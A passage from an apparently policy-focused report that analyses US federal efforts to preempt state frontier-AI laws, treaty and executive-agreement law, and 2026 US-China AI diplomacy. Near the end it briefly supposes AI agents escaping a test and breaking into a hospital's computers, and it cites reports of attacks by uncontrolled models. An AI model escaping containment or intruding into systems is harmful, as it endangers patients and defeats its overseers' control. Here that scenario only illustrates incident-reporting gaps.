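Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list, though the list itself would not invalidate any law. The task force may use the list to choose targets, the BEAD restriction applies to states whose laws are on it, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts when it is published.

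Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had not completed or announced the list, six weeks after it was due. Some online accounts say the list came out on 11 March, which conflicts with that report. There is no reliable sign that the department has published it since.

At a minimum, the Commerce Department's list must identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The frontier laws could fall only into the second group, and only if the department thinks their reporting requirements may be unconstitutional. ZwillGen expected transparency requirements to be among the targets. But a law that violates the First Amendment is invalid whether or not Commerce lists it, and a court would not have to accept the department's opinion.

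Publishing the list would also have drawbacks for the administration. The department would have to decide whether to name Republican states, and a listed state could more easily show a court that the federal government had singled it out. Without a list, states cannot tell whether their laws are safe and have little to challenge in court.

### Withholding broadband money

BEAD has about $21 billion left, roughly half its funding. The order attributes the savings to the administration's "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms, which made it easier for states to choose cheaper technologies such as satellite service. The order would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks, such as mapping coverage or teaching people to use the internet.

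The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was supposed to announce the restriction by 11 March. On 6 March it postponed its guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months, and in June the head of NTIA promised guidance "this summer". Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that by 29 September neither the spending guidance nor the AI notice had appeared, and six senators from both parties were asking for the guidance.

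The amount of money NTIA can threaten to withhold from states with AI laws may be shrinking. The agency announced in September that some of the $21 billion would go toward connecting homes and businesses left out of the first round (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). That is deployment money, which the order does not take away from these states.

If the notice appears, a court would probably start with *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court allowed this but said that conditions on federal funds must promote the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the program, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. The pressure on a state also must not amount to compulsion.

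The clarity requirement is the most serious problem for the administration. A state that accepts federal money enters something like a contract, so it must be able to know the terms. The 2021 law that created BEAD did not mention AI regulation, and states spent years preparing their plans under it. The administration's best reply is that the money in question is left over. States have not yet received approval to spend it, so a notice would tell them the terms before they accepted it.

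The reply does not settle whether NTIA may impose that condition itself. In *Dole*, Congress had written the condition into the statute. Roll Call notes that the BEAD statute lets NTIA approve "any use determined necessary" for the program's goals. That phrase concerns what a state may buy, and it is hard to read it as letting NTIA decide which states get money based on their laws on another subject. The Senate had also rejected a BEAD condition on state AI laws five months before Trump signed the order. The vote did not change the statute, but it makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given the department this power.

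The condition also has to relate to broadband. In *Dole* the connection was clear because young people were driving across state lines to drink where the age limit was lower, then driving home on highways Congress was funding. The order requires NTIA to describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws undermines BEAD networks and the AI applications that run on them. A commentator quoted by longform.social saw this as an attempt to meet the relatedness requirement, and thought the notice's explanation would be "the most interesting legal question". NTIA could argue that useful AI services increase demand for fast connections, which helps networks pay for themselves. It would have more trouble explaining how OpenAI's safety reports to California affect rural broadband access.

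A state would find it harder to prove compulsion. In 2012 the Supreme Court found compulsion where states that refused to expand Medicaid stood to lose funds worth more than a tenth of their budgets. The sums here are far smaller. The $1.4 billion in BEAD money that California accepted in November 2026 is less than 1% of one year's state budget.

*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California's utilities commission took the BEAD funding but wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight. The reported dispute was not about AI laws, but the state could make the same argument if NTIA later added an AI condition.

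The order also directs other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. Agencies often have more freedom over these programs than over a formula program like BEAD, so some of these conditions might survive in court, but each would need support in the statute that authorizes the grant.

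### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The order required the FTC to explain when that ban displaces state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs". The FTC missed the deadline by nearly four months, then sought comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

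Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have led customers to expect that their systems will try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a system toward an ideological goal deceives those customers. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", are not deceptive because the company did not design them. A company is not excused because a state required the steering. According to the FTC's press release (2026), a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

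A company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it does, which weakens the argument for preemption. A developer of hiring software that adjusts its rankings to comply with Colorado law can obey both Colorado and the FTC if it clearly and repeatedly tells employers about the adjustment. Under the proposed statement, truthful disclosure can prevent liability, although a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

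Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might respond that such laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 because they pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are too complicated to disclose properly. This theory is more plausible, but it relies on purpose-based preemption, which at least two justices want to abandon. State consumer protection laws have also operated alongside Section 5 for decades.

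An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a telephone case, the Supreme Court held that without such a grant an agency "literally has no power to act". The FTC does have power to stop deception, and a valid federal regulation can displace state law. But a policy statement only describes how the commission intends to use its power, and the Federal Register classifies this one as a notice. A court would interpret Section 5 for itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labeling rules displaced state injury claims, partly because the agency had announced that view without asking for comments. The FTC did ask for comments, so that objection would not apply to its statement.

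Commenters raised further objections. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the statement exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5 and would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warns that the statement's vague terms invite "jawboning", or informal pressure from officials on companies over what their systems produce. EPIC reverses the deception theory, arguing that a company that breaks state AI laws is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that follows them.

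The statement was still a proposal on 29 November. Even a final version would have little bearing on SB 53, which requires developers to publish information but does not regulate what their models answer. A state law would be more likely to fall under the FTC's theory if it required models to give secretly degraded answers to questions about making pathogens. A law requiring open refusals would be less exposed, since users can see a refusal.

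### A federal disclosure standard from the FCC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks. The order requires the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the closest in subject to SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Unlike a successful lawsuit, the proceeding could also replace the state rules with a federal one.

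The order did not give the FCC a fixed date, and the 90 days have not begun because the list has not been published. The commission could start sooner. EPIC describes an FCC proceeding on barriers to building wired networks, which began before the order, as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. It notes that state attorneys general and privacy groups filed comments in that proceeding in December 2025.

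The FCC has less authority to preempt state AI laws than the FTC does. Congress put it in charge of communications by wire and radio, and a company that trains an AI model is not a telephone carrier just because customers reach the model over the internet. The commission could cite a federal law against state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications service, and argue that some state AI rules burden the tools carriers use to run their networks. That argument might work against a state law on network software, but it would not support a national disclosure standard for frontier developers.

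The FCC has already lost a similar preemption case. After giving up most of its authority over broadband providers in 2017, it tried to stop states from filling the gap with their own net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court struck down that blanket preemption in 2019, reasoning that the FCC could not bar states from regulating where the agency itself lacked the power to regulate.

### The letter about Utah's HB 286

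On 12 February 2026, the White House sent a letter opposing HB 286, Utah's frontier disclosure bill. The letter called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast, which suggests that amendments such as a higher revenue threshold or a longer reporting deadline would not have satisfied the White House.

The letter did not rest on any legal theory and did not need one, because the White House is free to tell legislators what it thinks of a bill and they are not bound by its opinion.

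Utah's yearly session lasts 45 days, and about three weeks were left when the letter arrived, so opponents could defeat HB 286 by delaying it. The bill failed. It is hard to know how many votes the letter changed, but Republicans controlled the legislature and had obvious reasons to avoid a public fight with a Republican president. The bill also included child safety plans, and under the order, White House advisers were not to propose preempting state laws on that subject.

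HB 286 is the clearest known case of the administration acting against a specific frontier safety measure. The administration acted while the measure was still a bill, in a state governed by the president's own party.

### Why pressure can work without a court victory

A state has to defend its law for as long as a lawsuit lasts, and officials may choose to change the law rather than wait years for a ruling. Companies have to prepare for a law that might not last, and they can complain to the legislature about that. If the state then repeals the law, the repeal stands even if the federal argument was weak, and the administration has not had to win an appeal or persuade the Senate.

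The risk of losing federal money can have a similar effect before any is withheld. Suppose a state expects $200 million in leftover BEAD funds and is considering a frontier AI bill. Its broadband office will want the money, while the bill's benefits would be spread across the whole country. If legislators think there is a one-in-five chance that the bill would cost the state its grant, the expected loss is $40 million. They might drop the bill even if a court would have found the condition invalid, and NTIA would not have had to issue a notice that the state could challenge.

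The pressure works only while states believe the administration will carry out its threat. Axios reported that the missed deadlines were raising doubts about how forcefully it could follow through. States with strong support for their laws have largely gone ahead with them. New York and Illinois finished enacting their frontier laws in 2026, with the order already in place. The pressure seems to have worked best where state leaders already doubted the law, as in Colorado, or belonged to the President's party, as in Utah.

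A state that gives way may still face federal objections. Less than two months after Colorado replaced its law, the FTC criticized the new version too in a proposed statement, saying it might still hold AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

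## How the United States makes a binding promise, and whether states must keep it

A promise to another government, unlike an executive order, can sometimes displace state law by itself. But if a President agreed with other countries to limit the risk from frontier AI, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before the agreement bound American companies.

### The four instruments

The United States makes promises to other governments in four main forms, which *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) describes for members of Congress. The strongest is a treaty, which in American usage means an agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators voting have approved it, or 67 if all 100 vote. Senators can attach conditions to their approval, and the President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. In international law, "treaty" means any binding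 agreement between countries, so a foreign negotiator should check which sense the Americans mean.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, before or after the President signs the agreement. Lawyers call this a congressional-executive agreement. It needs a majority in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate. The United States has used this form for trade, when it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in the 1990s, and for arms control, when it accepted a temporary limit on its strategic nuclear weapons in 1972.

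A President can also make an agreement alone, relying on his own constitutional powers. Examples include the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War and many settlements of Americans' financial claims against foreign governments. These agreements bind the country under international law without a vote in Congress. Commentators estimate that executive agreements, with or without Congress's approval, make up more than 90% of American international agreements.

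The weakest form of international promise is a political commitment, which is not binding under international law. A well-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders, human rights and other matters. A government that breaks such a promise may lose other governments' trust.

| Instrument | Who must consent | Binding internationally | Enforceable in US courts | Overrides state law | How a later President can leave |
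| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes | Only if it is self-executing or Congress passes a statute | Yes, where courts can enforce it | Usually alone, by giving notice; the Supreme Court has never settled whether this is lawful |
| Agreement approved by both houses | President and a majority in each house | Yes | Same as for a treaty | Yes, where courts can enforce it | Presidents claim they can leave alone unless the statute restricts it; some scholars disagree |
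| Agreement by the President alone | President | Yes | Sometimes, mainly in settlements of financial claims | Sometimes, in the same areas | Alone |
| Political commitment | President | No | No | No | Alone, at any time |

A President who withdraws from an agreement does not repeal the statute that implements it. If Congress had enacted a limit on AI training, the limit would remain law until Congress repealed it, unless the statute tied the limit to the agreement.

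The executive branch has a lot of freedom in choosing the form of an international agreement. State Department rules direct officials to consider, among other things, whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, and how far it commits the whole nation. All three would favor involving Congress in an agreement to limit frontier AI. But courts have rarely questioned the executive's choice. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide the issue because it was a political question.

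The rule is firmer for weapons. A federal statute generally bars the executive branch from binding the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. The statute might cover an agreement that limited the Pentagon's own AI systems, but it is less clear that a company's commercial model counts as an armament.

Since September 2023, the Secretary of State has had to report significant political commitments to Congress every month and publish most of them within 120 days, along with the legal authority the administration claims for making them. A foreign government can then check whether American officials think they already have the power to do what they promised. The rule does not cover classified texts or commitments that rest on defense or intelligence authorities, so some commitments on AI security could stay secret.

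### Why a treaty may bind nobody at home

A treaty is self-executing if it becomes enforceable federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it. Justice Stephen Breyer gives an early example in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The 1783 peace treaty with Britain barred legal obstacles to debt collection by creditors on either side. Virginia had let its citizens settle debts to British creditors by paying a state fund. In 1796 the Court held that a debtor who had done so still owed his British creditor the money. Congress had passed no statute, so the treaty displaced Virginia's law by itself.

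Other treaties are promises to make law later, and a small difference in wording can decide which kind a treaty is. In 1829, the Court considered an 1819 treaty under which Spain's land grants in Florida "shall be ratified and confirmed", and concluded that Congress had to act first. Four years later, the justices saw the Spanish text, which translates as "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that the same provision took effect without Congress. The Senate can avoid this uncertainty by declaring a treaty non-self-executing when approving it, as it did for the main articles of a human rights covenant in 1992.

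Some treaty promises need a statute to take effect, however the drafters word them. Many courts and commentators think that a treaty cannot by itself exercise powers the Constitution reserves to Congress, and lower courts have treated spending money and creating crimes as such powers. An agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need money to pay inspectors, and perhaps criminal penalties for developers that defied an order to stop. If so, it would need a statute even if the President and 67 senators wanted the limit to take effect at once.

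As Mulligan explains, if an agreement requires legislation and Congress does not pass it, the United States may still be in default under international law. The government can reduce this risk by waiting to ratify until Congress has passed the statute.

Congress can also cause a breach later. When a federal statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, American courts apply whichever is newer. But overriding a treaty at home still leaves the country in breach of its duty to the other party, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, an explainer by the American Society of International Law. Judges therefore try to interpret the statute and the treaty as consistent.

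### *Avena* and *Medellín v. Texas*

The best-known case of a state defeating an international obligation of the United States is that of José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a treaty the United States ratified in 1969, required the police to tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He raised the police's failure only after his first appeal had failed, which was too late under Texas law.

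Mexico took his case and others like it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. The United States had agreed in a separate protocol to let the ICJ decide disputes about the convention. In *Avena*, on 31 March 2004, the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the convention and owed 51 Mexicans "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences. It let the United States choose the method but did not allow state deadlines to prevent the review.

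The 51 convictions came from state courts, so the federal government could not simply reopen them. On 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the country would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later, his administration gave notice that the United States was leaving the protocol. That would keep similar future disputes out of the ICJ, but it did not cancel the *Avena* judgment.

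Texas refused to comply. Its highest criminal court ruled that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that could override the state's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction. In the Supreme Court, the Bush administration argued on Medellín's side, and Ted Cruz argued for Texas as its solicitor general. Cruz later led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas on 25 March 2008. Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. But under the United Nations Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, and the majority read that phrase as a promise that the member's political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for noncompliance is to take the matter to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority doubted that the Senate had meant such judgments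 to bind American courts automatically, because that would have given up the option of not complying.

President Bush's memorandum could not turn the treaty obligation into domestic law. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, that requires either a self-executing treaty approved by the Senate or a statute passed by Congress, so legislators must agree in either case. Chief Justice John Roberts called Bush's reasons "plainly compelling" but held that a President may not make a treaty self-executing on his own.

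The administration also relied on cases in which Presidents had displaced state law by settling financial claims through executive agreements. The Court answered that those cases rested on a practice Congress had accepted for some 200 years. The government could not name one earlier instance of a President directing state courts to reopen final criminal judgments.

Breyer's dissent listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, and he found only two that went the other way. He also worried about some 70 other treaties with similar provisions for sending disputes to the ICJ. The older cases seem to favor his view. But the majority's approach has a practical advantage, because senators can judge from a treaty's wording whether they are voting for domestic law.

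Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Texas had no enforceable duty but urged it to comply anyway, since a hearing would be only a small burden. Oklahoma had already acted in May 2004, when its governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, partly because the convention also protects Americans arrested abroad.

Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, three weeks after the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to prevent the execution while the court considered a further request from Mexico. Later that month, the United States told the ICJ it agreed that *Avena* imposed an "obligation of result", meaning it had to provide the reviews, not merely try to. In *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009), the ICJ found that the execution put the United States in breach of the 2008 order.

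Under *Medellín*, Congress can still make states keep an American promise by passing a statute. It could have passed one requiring the reviews, but it did not.

A President who made a promise about AI would be in Bush's position if keeping the promise depended on state officials. Suppose he promised to give another government every serious AI incident report that an American company had filed with a public authority. California's emergency office may share such reports with federal officials but does not have to. If it declined, the President could not order it to hand them over. This would be less of a problem for a limit on training, because the company rather than the state would have to act, and Congress could authorize a federal agency to give the company orders directly.

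### Congress's power to carry out a treaty

Congress has broad power to pass the missing statute. In the early twentieth century it tried to protect migratory birds, but two federal trial courts ruled that wildlife was left to the states under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to them the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada. Congress then passed a new statute to carry out the treaty, and Missouri challenged the statute.

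In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on a subject that the Tenth Amendment might otherwise leave to the states. Missouri could not keep its own hunting rules in place of the federal ones.

If this is right, the President and the Senate can enlarge Congress's powers by making a treaty with a willing foreign government. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas objected to that in 2014, and some scholars argue that *Holland* does not apply to executive agreements. The Court has not overruled *Holland*. The dispute may matter little for frontier AI, because Congress could probably regulate developers under its power over interstate commerce. *Holland* would matter if a court held that this power did not cover some use of AI, perhaps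 a company's use of a model only inside its own laboratory.

The law in *Holland* applied to hunters and did not order a state legislature to act, so the case gives Congress no clear way around the anti-commandeering rule in *Murphy*.

The Court has since limited how broadly these statutes can be read. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had used the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the lover's thumb. The defendant asked the Court to overturn or limit *Holland*. The majority declined to reconsider it and ruled for her on a narrower ground. It presumed that Congress had not meant to intrude on the states' traditional authority over local crime, and found nothing in the statute clear enough to overcome that presumption.

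Congress would therefore need to specify what conduct a statute carrying out an AI agreement covers. Suppose the statute banned "any use of AI that creates an unacceptable danger to life". After *Bond*, a court might well refuse to apply the ban to a landlord whose faulty AI heating system made a tenant ill, since state law ordinarily covers that kind of harm. The court would have much less reason to refuse to apply a ban on specified training runs above 10^26 operations. Congress should be just as clear about whether stricter state laws remain in force.

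### A worked example: an agreed limit on training

Suppose the United States and several other countries agree to stop any training run if the resulting model would have more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand people. An assessor whom all the governments accept estimates the chance at three in a thousand for a California company's run. The company disputes the estimate and keeps training.

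If the agreement is a political commitment, the President can criticize the company in public or ask it to stop, but the company may refuse. The United States would then have broken its commitment without violating international law.

If the President alone made a binding agreement to halt a company's training run, the United States would be in breach for as long as the run continued, but the company could probably continue it legally. The government might cite the cases on financial claims, but Presidents have no comparable history of halting private industrial work by international agreement. Displacing state law would not help much, because no California law requires the run to continue, and there would still be no federal law forbidding it.

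A treaty would have a better chance. If its text were clearly self-executing, a judge might order the company to stop. The government would still need a statute to impose criminal penalties or spend money on inspections, and the company would argue that a treaty cannot regulate private business without a statute.

An agreement approved by both houses seems the most practical choice, because Congress could approve the agreement and enact the limit in a single law. The House would have to pass the statute in any case, and in the Senate the law would usually need 60 votes instead of 67. For the limit to be enforceable, the statute would need to:

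- define the training runs it covers and require developers to notify a federal agency before starting one;
- name the assessor, the method of assessment and a way to resolve disputes over the result;
- set the limit at the agreed level, or authorize an agency to set it there;
- require the agency to stop any run that exceeds the limit, and provide penalties for a company that refuses;
- specify whether states may set stricter limits.

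The fourth item matters because if stopping a run were optional, as it is under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the agency could choose not to act and leave the United States in breach. The statute should also keep a stop order in force while the company appeals, because a training run can end within months, sooner than many lawsuits.

Without a new statute, the President would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The most promising is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him direct materials and facilities toward national defense and make companies fill defense orders first. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require developers to report on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President could probably demand such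 reports again. He might also slow a run by requiring a data center to do military work first. A ban on training would be much harder to justify under a law meant mainly to secure supplies. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The President might use it to stop a training run funded by a foreign government. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training its own model on its own computers. Export controls could keep the company from sending the finished model abroad, but they would not stop it from training the model in California. The government could also stop buying from the company, but the company might decide that the model was worth more than the contracts.

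If the President simply ordered officials to shut down the data center, the company would cite the Supreme Court's decision against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A judge might hesitate to intervene if officials showed that a disaster was close. But the agreed limit would also cover runs like this one, where the assessor expects harm in only three cases in a thousand.

### Speaking for the country and delivering what was said

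The President's authority to speak to other governments is much wider than his power to carry out what he promises them. The Supreme Court has held that he alone negotiates treaties, and in *Medellín* it did not question his leading role in foreign policy. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to treat him as speaking for the United States, but less reason to assume that American law will change because he said it would. Congress has declared, in a provision with no legal force, that the executive branch should not promise other countries specific legislation without Congress's authorization.

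A President can most reliably keep promises about what the executive branch does itself. He can have federal scientists test AI models and share many of the results with another government, or keep a channel open for warnings about incidents. When the Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, it argued in part that a President may make an agreement that existing law already lets him carry out. Critics reply that he still needs authority to make the agreement itself. Even if the administration was right, its argument would not support a promise to stop private training runs, because no existing law clearly lets a President stop them.

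The President can word a promise so that he can keep it without anyone else's agreement. If he promised to ask Congress for a limit on training, he could keep his word by sending it a bill, even if Congress rejected it. He could keep a promise that no American company would exceed the limit only if Congress passed the bill or every company complied voluntarily. The first promise is safer for him to make, but keeping it would not stop the training run in California.

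## What the United States has told other governments about frontier AI

The United States has no publicly known binding agreement with another government that limits the risk from frontier AI. Since 2023, it has addressed the subject only through political commitments and weaker statements, such as speeches. Through most of 2026 the Trump administration urged other countries to regulate AI lightly, but in the autumn it also reached modest safety understandings with China.

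### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI summit, in Britain. They agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and said they would work together on the risks. The declaration set no limit on risk and left each country to choose its own policies.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit on risk. The United States and 26 other countries agreed to identify common thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without proper safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China did not sign. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its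 risk below those thresholds.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump could drop all of these commitments without formally withdrawing, because none was binding. In February 2025 his administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which lacked the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. That September Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. But Chinese and American experts were still building on the Lima statement in unofficial talks, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

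The administration did sign the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, but only after a dispute that delayed the summit's end by a day. Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026), a Romanian article, reports that the United States rejoined once the text described its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organizations backed the declaration, which endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and proposes a shared library of testing tools. The administration seems to object more to any text that might oblige it to act than to discussing AI safety abroad.

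### The Carolina Principles

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and has used it to promote light regulation. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles on 2 September. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes them as non-binding guidelines. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators, work with industry on vetting new technologies, and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products. According to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες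 ΤΝ* (2026), the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen also supported innovation but warned of new threats, pointing to recent attacks by uncontrolled models. She called for close international coordination.

The principles would make a risk ceiling harder to administer because they discourage creating a new body to estimate each model's risk. They would not rule out assigning those estimates to an existing body, such as the Commerce Department's CAISI.

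G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their December summit in Florida, which had produced no result by early December.

### The September agreement with China

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

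The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This time Trump gave the job to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads trade negotiations with China. Quartz (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China preferred technical exchanges to political talks. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the trade negotiations and says the first session has taken place.

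This gives the dialogue senior officials on both sides who already meet regularly, but it also exposes the safety talks to trade disputes. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Treasury also does not supervise frontier developers, so Bessent would need other agencies' help with most of what he might want to offer.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They match closely, with three differences:

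- The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is the administration's new official name for all AI, whatever a system can do.
- In the American text the dialogue already exists. In the Chinese text the two sides have agreed to establish it.
- The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

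According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government's text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The disagreement over a name does little harm, but it means the two governments' accounts already differed on a point the White House had announced as settled.

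The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In earlier talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

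Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. The published texts leave it unclear whether Washington must warn Beijing, or how soon. American officials might not know about the break-in, because the company might have no legal duty to report it. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would give the federal government information to pass on.

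The agreement fits the description of a political commitment, since neither text contains legally binding language. If the State Department considers it significant enough to fall under the publication rule for such commitments, an official text should be public by about late January 2027.

Neither government presented the dialogue as a way to limit what developers may do. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead said that AI should always stay under human control. Kratsios wrote afterwards that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

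### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

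Testing before release was not in the September texts, and it is more relevant to frontier developers than anything else the administration has offered China. But in the speech, Bessent was telling an American audience what he expected. He offered to exchange testing methods and did not promise that any model would have to pass a test. The administration could honor that offer by sending CAISI's scientists to explain their work, even if every American developer refused to give them access to its next model.

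### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He put the point in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
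- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The three versions set different rules. A drone that finds and destroys one supply truck without human approval breaks the first version but probably not the other two, because destroying one truck is hardly a major operation. Being "involved" could also mean very little. For example, a general might approve a campaign in the morning and let software choose several hundred targets by evening.

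VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, according to CNA.

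Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, and leaders do reach unwritten understandings. China also had little reason to contradict Bessent. But if the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised, they would have no agreed text to consult. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments publicly endorsed it.

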